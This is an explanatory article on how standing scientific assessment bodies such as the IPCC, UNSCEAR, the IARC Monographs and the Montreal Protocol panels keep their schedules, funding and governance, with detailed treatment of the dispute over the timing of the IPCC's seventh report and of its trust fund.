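# Standing scientific assessment bodies for hazardous technologies: how their schedules, funding, leadership and review are sustained

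## What standing assessment bodies are and which have lasted

A scientific assessment is a structured expert judgement of what existing research shows, written for decision-makers such as ministers, treaty negotiators and regulators. A standing assessment body is an organisation that repeatedly produces such assessments of the same hazard. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which published its first report in 1990. Others cover radiation, the causes of cancer, the ozone layer and, more recently, artificial intelligence. The oldest has operated since 1955.

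### Assessment, research, regulation

*A Critical Assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) follows the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues in defining an assessment as any attempt to review what experts know about a specific problem, judge how good the evidence is, and offer findings that bear on a solution. The practice goes back to the nineteenth century, when vaccination was one of its main subjects.

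Assessors usually evaluate studies rather than run them, but some also conduct research or ask others to do it. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) convenes experts to judge the work of others and also has its own research programme, the only one inside the World Health Organization, according to IARC (2018). When governments asked the IPCC for a report on 1.5 °C of warming, it found too little literature on the question and called on researchers to produce some before a cut-off date.

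Regulation is separate from assessment. The UN's radiation committee estimates how much radiation people receive and how it affects them, and governments use those estimates to set protective measures, according to the committee's own description, reproduced by GreenFacts. Some laws, however, tie regulation to assessments. California lists a chemical as a carcinogen if IARC or one of a few other authorities has identified it as causing cancer, so an expert group's finding can have legal effects that the group never voted on.

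Most assessments are one-off. A government or agency convenes a committee, which dissolves after delivering its report. The US National Research Council alone produces more than 200 reports a year, according to the radio station CAI. A standing body reports repeatedly, and one benefit is that it builds a track record. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) observes that few readers can check the science themselves, so they judge it by the process, by who took part, and by whether the organisation has been right before. A standing body can therefore gain credibility from having been right, but it also has to find new chairs, recruit authors again, and answer for mistakes it published years ago.

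### The main cases

The UN General Assembly founded the Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) on 3 December 1955, and it still cites the founding resolution when it asks the committee to continue, as in *Effects of atomic radiation* (2019). In its 2020 resolution of the same name, the Assembly again stressed that the committee must meet every year for its report to reflect the latest findings. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) funds the committee and has also set up a trust fund for voluntary contributions. The Assembly welcomed the trust fund while urging UNEP to strengthen the regular funding.

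In each volume of IARC's Monographs, a group of experts decides how strong the evidence is that a substance or exposure can cause cancer, and puts it in a class that runs from "carcinogenic to humans" to "not classifiable". IARC dates the first Monographs meeting to 1971. A document called the Preamble sets out the working rules. *Evolution of the IARC Monographs Preamble from early investigations and reviews*, by Saracci and Schubauer-Berigan, traces its origins to the 1960s. IARC's participating states pay for the agency, and the grants database Grantome shows that the US National Cancer Institute has supported the Monographs programme directly.

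The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, requires its parties to reassess their controls on ozone-depleting chemicals at least every four years from 1990, and to convene expert panels beforehand. The AI bodies are a university study with a private endowment, a report that governments commissioned at a summit, and a UN panel.

| Body | Hazard | Founded | Founder | Main payers | Promised interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
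| UNSCEAR | Ionising radiation | 1955 | UN General Assembly | UNEP; voluntary trust fund | Yearly session and report |
| IARC Monographs | Causes of cancer | 1971 (first meeting) | IARC | IARC's participating states; US National Cancer Institute | No fixed date for any one agent; advisers periodically set priorities |
| IPCC | Climate change | 1988 | World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and UNEP | Voluntary trust fund; host governments; authors' unpaid time | One full assessment per cycle, length not fixed |
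| Montreal Protocol panels | Ozone depletion | Late 1980s | Parties to the treaty | Treaty trust fund; governments and experts' employers | At least every four years |
| One Hundred Year Study on AI | Effects of AI on society | 2014 | Eric and Mary Horvitz, with Stanford University | Private endowment | Every five years |
| International AI Safety Report | Risks of advanced AI | 2023 | Governments at the Bletchley Park summit | UK government | About yearly, ahead of AI summits |
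| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI | 2025 | UN General Assembly | United Nations | Yearly |

### How the IPCC fits together

Other bodies have adopted the IPCC's vocabulary, and the IPCC's parts are easy to confuse. Hughes (2024), a political scientist, divides the IPCC into five units: the panel, the bureau, the technical support units, the secretariat and the authors.

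The members of the IPCC are 195 governments, whose representatives meet in a plenary at least once a year. The plenary decides the budget, the work programme, the outline of each report and the mandates of the working groups, and it elects the leadership. It works by consensus, so in principle one government can hold up a budget or an outline. Having states as members makes the IPCC *intergovernmental*, as distinct from an *international* assessment, which brings together scientists from several countries.

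Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers impacts, adaptation and vulnerability, and Working Group III covers mitigation, or ways to limit warming. A separate task force writes the methods countries use to count their emissions. A full assessment generally consists of one report from each working group and a synthesis (IPCC 2021). Between full assessments, the panel also commissions special reports on single topics. The reports have grown longer as the literature has grown. Livingston, in *Reports*, puts the Working Group I report at around 400 pages in 1990 and more than 1,500 in 2021.

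The bureau is the IPCC's elected scientific leadership. Its 34 members are the chair, the vice-chairs, and the co-chairs and vice-chairs of the working groups, who all serve for one cycle without pay from the IPCC. The chair also leads a smaller executive committee, which handles matters that cannot wait for the next plenary, including possible errors in published reports.

Two sets of staff do the administrative work. The secretariat, in the WMO's building in Geneva, organises the plenaries and runs the trust fund that governments pay into. Each working group also has a technical support unit, which helps the co-chairs produce their report. According to an older IPCC page, *Structure*, the government of the developed-country co-chair hosts and pays for the unit. For the seventh cycle, France hosts the Working Group I unit, while the Netherlands and Singapore share the one for Working Group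 II. Much of the daily work on a report is therefore done by staff whose pay the plenary does not control. Hughes argues that this administrative authority matters alongside scientific and political authority, which get most of the attention.

Hundreds of authors write each report, and the IPCC does not pay them either. Governments and observer organisations nominate candidates, and the working group's bureau chooses among them. Each chapter usually has two coordinating lead authors, one from a developed and one from a developing country, with a team of lead authors under them. Contributing authors supply a passage, a graph or some data. At least two review editors per chapter check that the team has dealt properly with outside comments. At the end, governments go through the summary for policymakers line by line with the authors.

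The IPCC has no legal personality and its procedures are not treaties, as the legal scholar Olivier Leclerc notes in De Pryck and Hulme's volume. In 1991 the procedures were a short text of twelve points. They now run to several dozen pages, most of which the plenary added as difficulties came up.

### Why governments wanted it

The IPCC had a predecessor, the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, which lasted about four years. In 1985, UNEP, the WMO and the International Council of Scientific Unions sponsored a workshop in Villach, Austria, where scientists attending in a personal capacity concluded that the first half of the twenty-first century would bring a greater rise in temperature than any in human history. The three sponsors set up the group in July 1986 with six members, two from each sponsor.

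*Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) reconstructs what went wrong, partly from the recollections of people involved. Agrawala had worked for the IPCC in 1994–95. The group had no budget, no list of questions to answer, and no duty to report to anyone, even the governing bodies of its own sponsors. Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist who sat on it, recalled that it had "no money and no muscle", and one close observer likened its members to private consultants to the three agency heads.

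Another member, Gordon Goodman, raised money from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund for two workshops in 1987. The second proposed that policymakers cap warming at 0.1 °C per decade. Agrawala strongly criticizes this, arguing that the choice of a tolerable rate is a value judgement that scientists had no special standing to make, and that overcommitted members of the Advisory Group had little control over the meetings held in its name. A participant on the other side of the debate, writing for the Environmental Defense Fund, came close to agreeing and suggested that the group's main accomplishment may have been to give official cover to a more activist set of experts. The group last met in 1990. The volumes from its workshops came out that year but were overshadowed by the IPCC's first report.

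The replacement was largely an American compromise. UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, had just negotiated an ozone convention and wanted one for climate, so he wrote to the US Secretary of State to press for action. The US agencies disagreed about how to respond. The Department of Energy objected that government officials had not prepared the Villach report. The White House thought the evidence too weak to justify expensive policy. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department favoured a treaty but wanted governments involved in the science first. An intergovernmental assessment suited both opponents and supporters of a treaty, because it would delay a treaty while preparing for one. The WMO adopted the idea in mid-1987, and the first plenary met in November 1988.

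By Agrawala's dates, the decision to create the IPCC came before both the 1987 workshops and the Toronto climate conference of June 1988, which some accounts credit with bringing the panel about. The International Science Council, the successor to one of the Advisory Group's three sponsors, gives a simpler account: policymakers grasped how serious the findings were and wanted an official group under the direct control of national representatives. Agrawala's account agrees about control but gives a different and better-documented motive, which is that some of those who backed the new panel hoped it would slow things down.

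### Credibility, legitimacy and salience

The panel gave governments more than delay. Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations for the 1992 climate convention, told Agrawala that it had educated officials about the problem and made them more ready to negotiate. The drawback, in Agrawala's judgement, was that many people came to see the summaries as political bargains, which at times damaged their scientific credibility.

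Most scholars describe this sort of exchange with three terms from Cash and colleagues. *Credibility* is whether an audience thinks the information meets scientific standards. *Legitimacy* is whether it thinks the process was fair and took its own concerns and circumstances into account. *Salience* is whether it thinks the information arrives in time and bears on a choice it faces. All three are perceptions, so a ministry and farmers can judge the same report differently. Cash and colleagues argue that a report that falls below a threshold on any one of the three is likely to go unused, however well it does on the other two. Their example for salience is the Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s. Its main intended readers, the parties to the biodiversity convention, had little interest in the questions its scientists chose to answer and largely ignored it.

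Improving an assessment on one standard can weaken it on another. If officials help frame the questions, the answers become more useful to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics has shaped the science. Excluding officials reduces that suspicion but also makes them less interested in the assessment. The IPCC deliberately included governments and accepted the risk of suspicion. When the climatologist Stephen Schneider doubted in the mid-1980s that another assessment was worth the effort, Bolin replied that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their own people had taken no part. Giving every government a seat met that objection, but it also gave every government a say in the summary. Sometimes a single step helps on every standard. Scientists from poorer countries can bring in evidence that a northern team would have missed, which makes a report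 sounder as well as fairer.

Cash and colleagues built the scheme on four cases: water management on the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, agricultural research, and North Atlantic fisheries. None of these is a global hazard assessment on a repeating schedule. Cash and colleagues admit that they found no formula for balancing the three qualities, and they do not say where the thresholds lie, which makes it a little too easy to explain any failure afterwards by saying that one of the three fell short. Their follow-up article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), claims only that efforts which raise all three at once are "more likely to be effective". Others have since applied the scheme to new fields; *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* uses it for health advice, with "quality" and "relevance" in place of credibility and salience. The terms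 are handy, as their spread suggests, but they concern whether anyone uses an assessment, not whether the body behind it will still have staff and money in ten years.

### The trouble with a list of survivors

Every long-lived body in the table has governments or a UN agency behind it, but this doesn't show that official sponsorship helps a body last. A feature that all the survivors share may be just as common among the bodies that ended, so both groups have to be compared. The Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, which did not last, also had official sponsors. Two of the three, the WMO and UNEP, went on to found the IPCC, and Bolin, one of the group's six members, became the IPCC's first chairman.

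However, the Advisory Group and the IPCC differed in funding, membership, mandate and reporting duties, so comparing them cannot show which difference explains why only the IPCC lasted. The US Congress set up its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 with a budget, a legal mandate and an obvious client, all of which the Advisory Group lacked, yet the office closed in 1995 when Congress stopped funding it. Survival is also a poor measure of worth, because a body can continue after people stop reading its reports, or close because it has answered its question.

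The research literature is skewed in the same way as the list. De Pryck and Hulme report that a 2010 review covered more than 100 articles about the IPCC as an institution. They estimate that the number has since grown about fourfold, with at least one new article a week, and that no other global environmental assessment has been studied as much. People who want a new body therefore model it on the one they have read about. They have called for an "IPCC" for antimicrobial resistance, migration, food systems and chemical waste, and the biodiversity panel that governments founded in 2012 is nicknamed "the IPCC for biodiversity". Pearce and Mahony (2023) warn that copying the IPCC can go wrong unless someone first works out what it does in climate science and politics. The AI bodies are too new to count as evidence on either side, since the oldest is twelve years old and the General Assembly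 created the UN panel only in August 2025.

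## How a fixed schedule is set, kept and missed

Governments can write an assessment's schedule into a treaty or a national law, or they can let the body set new dates for each report. The difference matters most when someone wants a report delayed. Missing a date set in law breaks a rule, but when a body sets its dates by consensus, a government can delay the report by not agreeing to them.

### Where the dates come from

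The Montreal Protocol's four-year rule is a single paragraph, *Article 6*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's UN office. Governments have the legal duty to assess the controls, and they need reports from expert panels to do it. They must convene the panels at least a year before each assessment, and the panels then have a year to report.

At first the parties to the Montreal Protocol set report deadlines by counting back from their meetings. An early decision published by the Ozone Secretariat called for a report on new science ten months before the second Meeting of the Parties. A consolidated report, which added environmental, economic and technical findings, had to reach governments at least eight months before the meeting. The panels are now permanent. After each round of reports, the parties decide what the next one should cover and when it is due, according to the Ozone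 Secretariat's *Ensuring the viability of Montreal Protocol operations* (2026). For the current round they chose 31 December 2026 for the main reports and 30 April 2027 for a synthesis.

In the United States, Congress has written fixed intervals for scientific reviews into several laws. The Global Change Research Act of 1990 requires a committee of federal agencies to send the President and Congress an assessment, known as the National Climate Assessment, at least every four years. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on six common air pollutants, and the science behind them, every five years, with the first reviews due by the end of 1980. If a review is late, the old limit stays in force. The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003 required the National Academies to conduct an outside review of the federal nanotechnology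 programme every three years, with safety as only one of the subjects covered.

No treaty or law sets the interval between IPCC reports. The co-chairs of the working groups propose dates that allow for drafting and review, and the plenary adopts them as part of a work plan for the cycle. Until recently this was a formality. According to the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, a reporting service whose writers sit in on the closed sessions, governments agreed the plans for the fifth and sixth reports "with little difficulty" (cited in Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is 'unprecedented' in IPCC history*, 2025). AR7 is the seventh assessment report.

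### How well the intervals have held

The table lists completed assessments by year. The overrun is the longest gap minus the promised interval. For the air quality reviews, the table shows two pollutants, lead and airborne particles, because the EPA reviews each pollutant separately.

| Assessment | Promised interval | Completed | Gaps in years | Longest overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol panels | 4 years at most | 1991, 1994, 1998, 2002, 2006, 2010, 2014, 2018, 2022 | 3, then 4 each time | None by assessment year |
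| IPCC | None fixed | 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014, 2023 | 5, 6, 6, 7, 9 | No promise to overrun |
| US National Climate Assessment | 4 years at most | 2000, 2009, 2014, 2018, 2023 | 9, 5, 4, 5 | 5 years |
| US air quality: lead | 5 years | 1978, 2008, 2016 | 30, 8 | 25 years |
| US air quality: particles | 5 years | 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012, 2020 | 10, 9, 6, 8 | 5 years |
| US nanotechnology review | 3 years, later 4 | 2006, 2013, 2016, 2020 | 7, 3, 4 | 4 years |

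The ozone panels have by far the best record, though their row lists the years in the assessments' titles, which makes the record look slightly better than it is because the printed volumes sometimes come later. *Assessment Panels*, an archived page about the panels' work, said the 2006 assessment would likely be published in early 2007. The scientific panel announced the findings of its 2022 report in January 2023, at the annual meeting of the American Meteorological Society. MyJoyOnline's *Ozone layer recovery on track to prevent a 0.5C increase* reported that the ozone layer was on track to recover within four decades, and that the panel had examined geoengineering for the first time and warned that it could have unintended effects on ozone. A delay of a few weeks does no harm, because the parties do not take up the reports until the following year.

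The tenth round was nearly complete in early December 2026. The scientific panel's timetable, published by NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, shows how much a body can plan when its end date is firm. Author teams formed in early 2025 and had to submit rough drafts by 7 April. Outside experts reviewed one full draft that autumn and were to review another in April 2026. Any paper the authors wanted to cite had to be accepted for publication by 1 June 2026. WMO's *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026) confirms that the meeting to finalise the report began on 20 July, as planned. By November the executive summary was on the page for NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, and the full report was due by the end of the year.

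The time between IPCC assessments has grown from five years to nine. The last cycle was unusually crowded, with three special reports on top of the main assessment, and the pandemic forced the panel to approve all three working group reports online. *Summary of the 63rd Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Templeton, Botchwey and Davenport, 2025) dates those approvals to August 2021, February 2022 and the spring of 2022. The synthesis report, which had no legal deadline, then ran so late that the panel held one plenary without it and adopted it at the next, in March 2023.

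### What makes a date stick

The main pressure on the ozone panels to deliver on time comes from the next meeting of governments. The parties have committed to reviewing their controls and have set the date by which they want the evidence. The panels' co-chairs attend the meetings and would have to explain a missing report. Nobody can fine a late panel, but a delay would leave delegates from nearly every country without the document they had asked for.

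Cost-cutting options drawn up by the Ozone Secretariat in 2026 provide some evidence that the treaty clause also matters. One option was to hold the Meeting of the Parties every two years instead of every year. Under that option, the four-year assessments required by the treaty would continue unchanged, with the next due in 2030, but the panels' yearly progress reports could be reduced to one every four years. The parties can make that change without amending the treaty because the yearly reports rest on later decisions, including the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/13*, which asked the technology panel to report annually.

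Deadlines in US statutes are not tied to such a meeting, and several have passed without any immediate consequence, but courts can enforce them. The Clean Air Act allows citizens to sue the EPA for failing to perform a duty with a fixed date. The American Lung Association used this provision in the early 1990s to force a review of the particle standards, and the EPA issued new ones in 1997. In 2004 the Missouri Coalition for the Environment sued over the lead standard, which dated from 1978. The court set a timetable, and in 2008 the EPA cut the permitted concentration to a tenth of the old limit. If the EPA had completed its five-yearly reviews on time, it might have tightened the limit many years sooner.

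A court has also enforced the climate assessment's deadline. After the first assessment in 2000, the Bush administration let the four-year deadline pass and argued that a series of narrower reports would meet the requirement. The Center for Biological Diversity and other groups sued, and in 2007 a federal judge in California ordered the government to produce an assessment by the end of May 2008, which it did. The fuller report now counted as the second National Climate Assessment followed in 2009.

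Litigation is a slow way to keep a schedule, because plaintiffs have to wait until the agency is late, win in court, and then wait again while the agency does the work under a new timetable. It also depends on someone being willing to pay for lawyers. The nanotechnology review had a statutory interval too, but its first and second reports were seven years apart, and the 2003 Act attached no consequence to a late report. Congress eventually relaxed the interval to four years, which was closer to how often the reviews were actually done.

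In late April 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the nearly 400 unpaid authors working on the sixth National Climate Assessment and told them that it was reconsidering the report's scope. It had already cancelled the contract that supplied much of the coordinating office's staff. That summer the website that held the five earlier assessments went offline. The American Geophysical Union and the American Meteorological Society invited papers for a joint collection on climate change in the United States, but said that it would not replace the official assessment.

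Dismissing the authors did not in itself break the four-year rule. The fifth assessment came out in November 2023, so the sixth is due by November 2027, and a court would probably treat any earlier complaint about lateness as premature. The 1990 Act broadly describes what an assessment must cover, but it does not specify how many people write it, how the government picks them, or whether they can stay until they finish. An administration might therefore meet the deadline with a short report by a few sympathetic authors that lacks most of what made the earlier reports useful.

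### The dispute over the IPCC's seventh report

The IPCC has no deadline set by treaty or enforceable in court, and since 2024 its member governments have been unable to agree on when to publish its next assessment. The dispute centers on the *global stocktake*, a review of collective progress that the Paris Agreement requires every five years, meant to inform countries' next climate pledges. The first stocktake ended at the Dubai summit in 2023 and drew on the IPCC's sixth report. The second is due to end in late 2028 at COP33, that year's UN climate summit.

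The IPCC's assessment cycle began in July 2023. In Istanbul in January 2024, governments agreed to publish the synthesis report in 2029 but did not agree on when to publish the three working group reports that come before it (Keating, 2026, *Q&A*). They failed again to agree on those dates in Sofia later that year. The next session, in Hangzhou in early 2025, ended more than 30 hours late, with governments agreeing on outlines for the reports but not on dates (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025, *62nd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-62)*).

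At Lima in October 2025, the co-chairs offered a compromise on their proposal to approve the three reports in May, June and July 2028. They moved the second approval to July and the third to September, and lengthened the review periods. Grenada called the result a "compromise of a compromise". Countries including Algeria, Jordan, Morocco, Tunisia and Zimbabwe still objected, and Russia and China wanted the work to run into 2029. The plenary let the working groups continue with the activities in the 2026 budget. Earlier that week, Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had called planning one year at a time the "worst option".

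The March 2026 session in Bangkok made even less progress. Skea had left the timeline off the draft agenda because he saw no sign that anyone would change position, but India, Saudi Arabia, China and others insisted on adding it. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026), some delegations then had no authority to negotiate, and some countries with small budgets had stayed at home because they did not expect the subject to come up. Governments could not agree on how to prepare the next discussion. India, Russia and Saudi Arabia wanted a task group of governments, while Antigua and Barbuda and several European countries preferred informal talks led by the chair.

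The sixth attempt, in Addis Ababa from 12 to 16 October 2026, at least widened the choice. Negotiators drew up seven options and cut them to four, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, sets out:

| Option | Climate science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation | Reports ready for COP33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | All three |
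| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | Two |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | One |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | All three |

Option 1 is the Lima compromise, and Option 3 follows submissions by Saudi Arabia and India. The two sides are closer than one might expect after three years of argument. Every option has the climate science report ready by May 2028, and the options differ by at most ten months on either of the other two reports.

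The stocktake's technical phase, in which experts and governments go through the evidence, closes in June 2028. Under all four options in the table, only the climate science report would be ready by then. Antigua and Barbuda had suggested dates in February, March and April 2028, which would have met the June date, but the chair accepted in a paper that this no longer looked feasible. By then, having the reports "in time for the stocktake" had come to mean having them in time for its final, political stage.

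Skea suspended the session on the Friday evening without a decision. He had warned in April that publishing in time for the stocktake would require an agreement by the end of 2026, and many people saw Addis Ababa as the last chance to reach one, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that meeting. The session resumed online in the first week of December. By then the timeline had become tied to the budget, because some governments objected to spending plans that seemed to assume one set of dates. Governments agreed a partial budget for 2027 and postponed the timeline decision to the next in-person plenary, in Singapore in March, as Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports.

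No one has formally rejected the 2028 dates, and authors are still drafting. But by Skea's own test, it will be too late to choose those dates when the panel next meets, so governments that wanted a later timetable needed only to prolong the argument.

### In time for 2028, or more time

Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, lists many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries as supporters of a 2028 deadline for the report. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya are among those opposed. Both sides include developing countries and appeal to their interests, so the dispute is not simply between rich and poor countries.

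The case for 2028 is that the reports would be ready for the stocktake, which informs the next round of national pledges. A report published a year later may have to wait another five years for a comparable opportunity. The Netherlands argued at Bangkok that missing the stocktake would "significantly lower" the reports' relevance to policy. Vanuatu argued that delay would deprive countries of scientific information before important international meetings. Skea pointed to the IPCC's own procedures, under which it should coordinate its sessions with related international meetings as far as possible. There is also precedent, since the fifth report informed the temperature goal of the Paris Agreement and the sixth informed the first stocktake.

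Opponents reply that a compressed schedule excludes people. Governments have to review long drafts of several reports, often in the same months as climate negotiations, and a small ministry may have only a few staff to do it. Kenya called a slower timeline a "great equaliser". More time would also let more research from poorly studied regions be published before the cut-off. Bomzan, who writes for the Third World Network, a group of NGOs, points out that the IPCC selected its authors only in August 2025, less than three years before the technical phase ends.

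India also argues from independence. It regards the stocktake as "extraneous" to the IPCC, which assesses climate science for everyone and has no rule requiring it to serve one review under one agreement. Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026) says that Saudi Arabia, India and Russia asked at Bangkok for the procedures to protect the timing of reports from "external factors". The panel has indeed never settled the matter. From 2017 it considered three ways of fitting its reports to the five-year stocktakes: a five-year cycle, a ten-year cycle with updates halfway, or the usual seven-year cycle with special reports in between. The group it set up to choose among them ended in deadlock.

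The argument about workload deserves more weight than some advocates of 2028 give it. Lindsey Fielder-Cook, who observed the Lima talks for the Quaker UN Office, told Carbon Brief that the blocking governments had "serious and genuine concerns" about equity and that the co-chairs had not engaged enough with their proposals. But she also noticed that small island states and many of the least developed countries, which have even less capacity, did not raise the same complaints about review periods. She suspected that some of the stated reasons concealed others. Lisa Schipper, a geographer who worked on the sixth report, called the refusal to set a deadline a "clear tactic" to play down climate science. Neither had access to the delegations' instructions, and a single motive is unlikely to explain the positions of both Kenya and Saudi Arabia.

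The long dispute has made participation harder. The December session took place online because the October one had failed. More than 30 African countries wrote beforehand to warn of unreliable electricity and internet connections, and fewer than ten were able to take part, according to a negotiator from Chad quoted in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the resumed session. In Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*, one scientist described how hard it was to accept a nomination as an author without knowing when the heaviest work would fall. Researchers who hope to have their papers cited also don't know the cut-off date, whereas ozone researchers were given theirs in writing well in advance.

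India's argument about political calendars is weaker than it looks, because any publication date comes before some decisions and after others. Moving two reports to 2029 would also have political effects, since it would keep them out of the stocktake. The IPCC could avoid this problem only by fixing its schedule long before anyone knew what would depend on it, which it can't do while it chooses new dates in each cycle.

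It is also hard to establish how many governments hold each view. The *Earth Negotiations Bulletin* reported a majority for the 2028 plan at Lima, but only 89 of the IPCC's 195 members attended that session, and 106 attended the one in Bangkok. The official records do not settle the question because governments have refused to approve the reports of three successive sessions, partly because they disagree about whether the reports should name the countries that spoke and count how many took each side. The IPCC decides by consensus, so the numbers carry no formal weight, as India and Saudi Arabia have both stressed.

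### Does a political deadline protect a schedule?

People who set up assessments often want to tie them to a summit or a treaty review, hoping that this will keep the report on time. The record gives this idea some support. The ozone reports are prepared for treaty meetings and have kept to their interval for more than thirty years. The IPCC has also met such deadlines. The 2015 Paris climate conference invited it to report on 1.5 °C of warming in 2018, and it approved the report that October. Its synthesis of the sixth assessment was late, but still came about nine months before the first stocktake ended.

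The IPCC's seventh report is a counterexample. Governments had approved the two previous work plans without much trouble, but their objections this time were mostly to the link with the stocktake. When a report's date determines whether it will influence a negotiation, a government that dislikes the likely influence has a reason to contest the date, and the IPCC's consensus rule gives it the means.

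But the stocktake may not be the whole cause. The same governments also fought over report outlines, a chapter on removing carbon dioxide from the sea, and the minutes of their own meetings. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin found that every session of the cycle had been contentious. Relations were bad enough that governments might have fought over the timeline even without a stocktake in 2028. The ozone schedule may also have held because ozone is an easier subject, since fewer industries are at stake and the problem is visibly improving.

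Two differences in procedure still seem likely to matter. The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed their four-year interval before any particular report was being planned, so governments don't get a chance to reopen it every few years. Their scientific panel also agrees its key messages at a meeting of scientists and reviewers, without the line-by-line government approval that the IPCC requires. Much of the IPCC dispute concerns the time governments need to review drafts and attend approval sessions, so a body that asks less of governments at those stages has less to negotiate with them when it sets its schedule.

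The IPCC's 1.5 °C report shows that a political date can work when governments accept it along with the request for the report. That approach can no longer help with the seventh assessment. A permanent rule on timing would need the consent of the same governments that cannot agree on this one schedule. The most specific proposal so far, from Saudi Arabia, India and Russia, would not take the stocktake into account at all.

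## Who pays, and what happens when payments fall

A standing assessment body can run short of money because its donors give less or the governments in charge of it fail to approve a budget. The IPCC had both problems in 2026. It publishes detailed accounts, so readers can see who pays for what and work out how long the money would last if nothing changed.

### What an IPCC assessment costs

The plenary controls only one part of the IPCC's finances, the trust fund. Host governments, two UN agencies and the authors' employers pay for much of the rest. Amounts below are in Swiss francs (CHF), each worth somewhat more than a US dollar.

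| Cost | Who pays | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Travel for poorer countries, meetings, most secretariat staff, translation | Trust fund | CHF 6.9 million spent in 2025 |
| Technical support units | Host governments | About CHF 1 million a year for one unit |
| Two senior posts, offices, administration | WMO and UNEP | No total; WMO now charges CHF 300,000 a year of it to the fund |
| Authors' time | Their employers, or the authors themselves | Perhaps CHF 18 million over a cycle |

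Travel is the fund's largest single expense. In its budget papers for the Lima session, the IPCC (2025) budgeted CHF 4,000 for each journey. The proposed 2026 budget allowed for nearly 1,370 journeys, mostly by authors, at a total of CHF 5.5 million out of CHF 12.1 million. With other meeting costs included, meetings account for 57% of the budget. About a quarter goes to the secretariat, and the rest covers expenses such as editing, translation, software and publicity.

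Only people from developing countries and "economies in transition", mostly former communist states, qualify for the travel money. Everyone else relies on a government or an employer. At Lima the fund supported 78 of the 323 participants, including secretariat staff and translators, according to the IPCC's *Report by the Secretariat* (2026). A plenary budget normally covers 120 journeys. Doubling that number to bring more delegates from poorer countries would add CHF 480,000 a session, according to a paper the secretary gave the Lima session, the IPCC's *Cost implications of extending additional Trust Fund support for developing country* (2025).

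The IPCC budgets considerably more than it spends. The revised budget for 2025 was CHF 10.4 million, about 50% more than the CHF 6.9 million that the fund paid out. Some planned meetings move to a later year, and others cost less than the standard rates.

Japan finances the technical support unit for the IPCC's task force on counting emissions and sends the money through the IPCC's accounts. It contributed CHF 1.25 million in 2014 and CHF 0.99 million in 2024. If the three working groups' units each cost about the same, all four would cost about CHF 4 million a year, roughly what all donors together gave the trust fund in 2025. This is an extrapolation from one unit, and the others may be larger.

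The WMO provides the secretariat's offices and pays the IPCC's secretary, while UNEP pays the deputy secretary. The WMO also used to supply most of the administrative services free, but the 2026 budget moved CHF 300,000 of those services onto the IPCC's trust fund. This raised the fund's costs without giving the secretariat anything extra.

Authors' time may well be the largest contribution after the fund itself. Authors volunteer hundreds of hours, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*, and more than 600 of them are writing the main reports of the seventh assessment. If each gives 500 hours at CHF 60 an hour, their work is worth CHF 18 million. Both the hours and the rate are guesses, and chapter coordinators probably give far more time. The fund would spend CHF 33 million from 2026 to 2029 if it carried out all its plans.

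### A short list of donors

Contributions to the trust fund are voluntary, and most governments make none. In 2024 only 26 of the 195 members paid, along with the European Union, UNEP and the secretariat of the UN climate convention. The United States, France and Norway together gave almost half of the CHF 5.3 million total.

Countries that pay more do not get a larger say, since the plenary works by consensus. The IPCC's list of donors, which goes back to 1989, has no entry for India and shows totals of CHF 16,500 from Saudi Arabia and CHF 300,000 from Russia. All three countries have been prominent in the dispute over the timetable. The small island states on the other side have also given very little, so it would be unfair to make too much of this. China's cash payments are also small, but it shares the hosting of one support unit and provided the venue for the Hangzhou session.

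The table shows the contributions recorded in selected years, in millions of francs. Rounding means that some rows do not add up exactly.

| Year | United States | European Union | All others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.96 | 0.14 | 2.28 | 4.38 |
| 2017 | 0 | 0.29 | 4.34 | 4.62 |
| 2022 | 1.40 | 1.82 | 4.77 | 7.99 |
| 2023 | 1.35 | 3.15 | 4.32 | 8.81 |
| 2024 | 1.45 | 0.04 | 3.81 | 5.29 |

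The United States has provided 30% of the fund's general contributions since 1989, but it has stopped paying twice. It first stopped in 2017, Donald Trump's first year as president. It had supplied 45% of the money in 2016, but total contributions still rose in 2017 because other donors nearly doubled theirs. Britain raised its contribution from CHF 0.14 million to CHF 0.60 million, and Norway from CHF 0.06 million to CHF 0.45 million. In 2018, France pledged a further CHF 4.7 million and Denmark a further CHF 1.5 million, payable over several years. The United States resumed paying smaller sums that year and was back to CHF 1.3 million by 2021.

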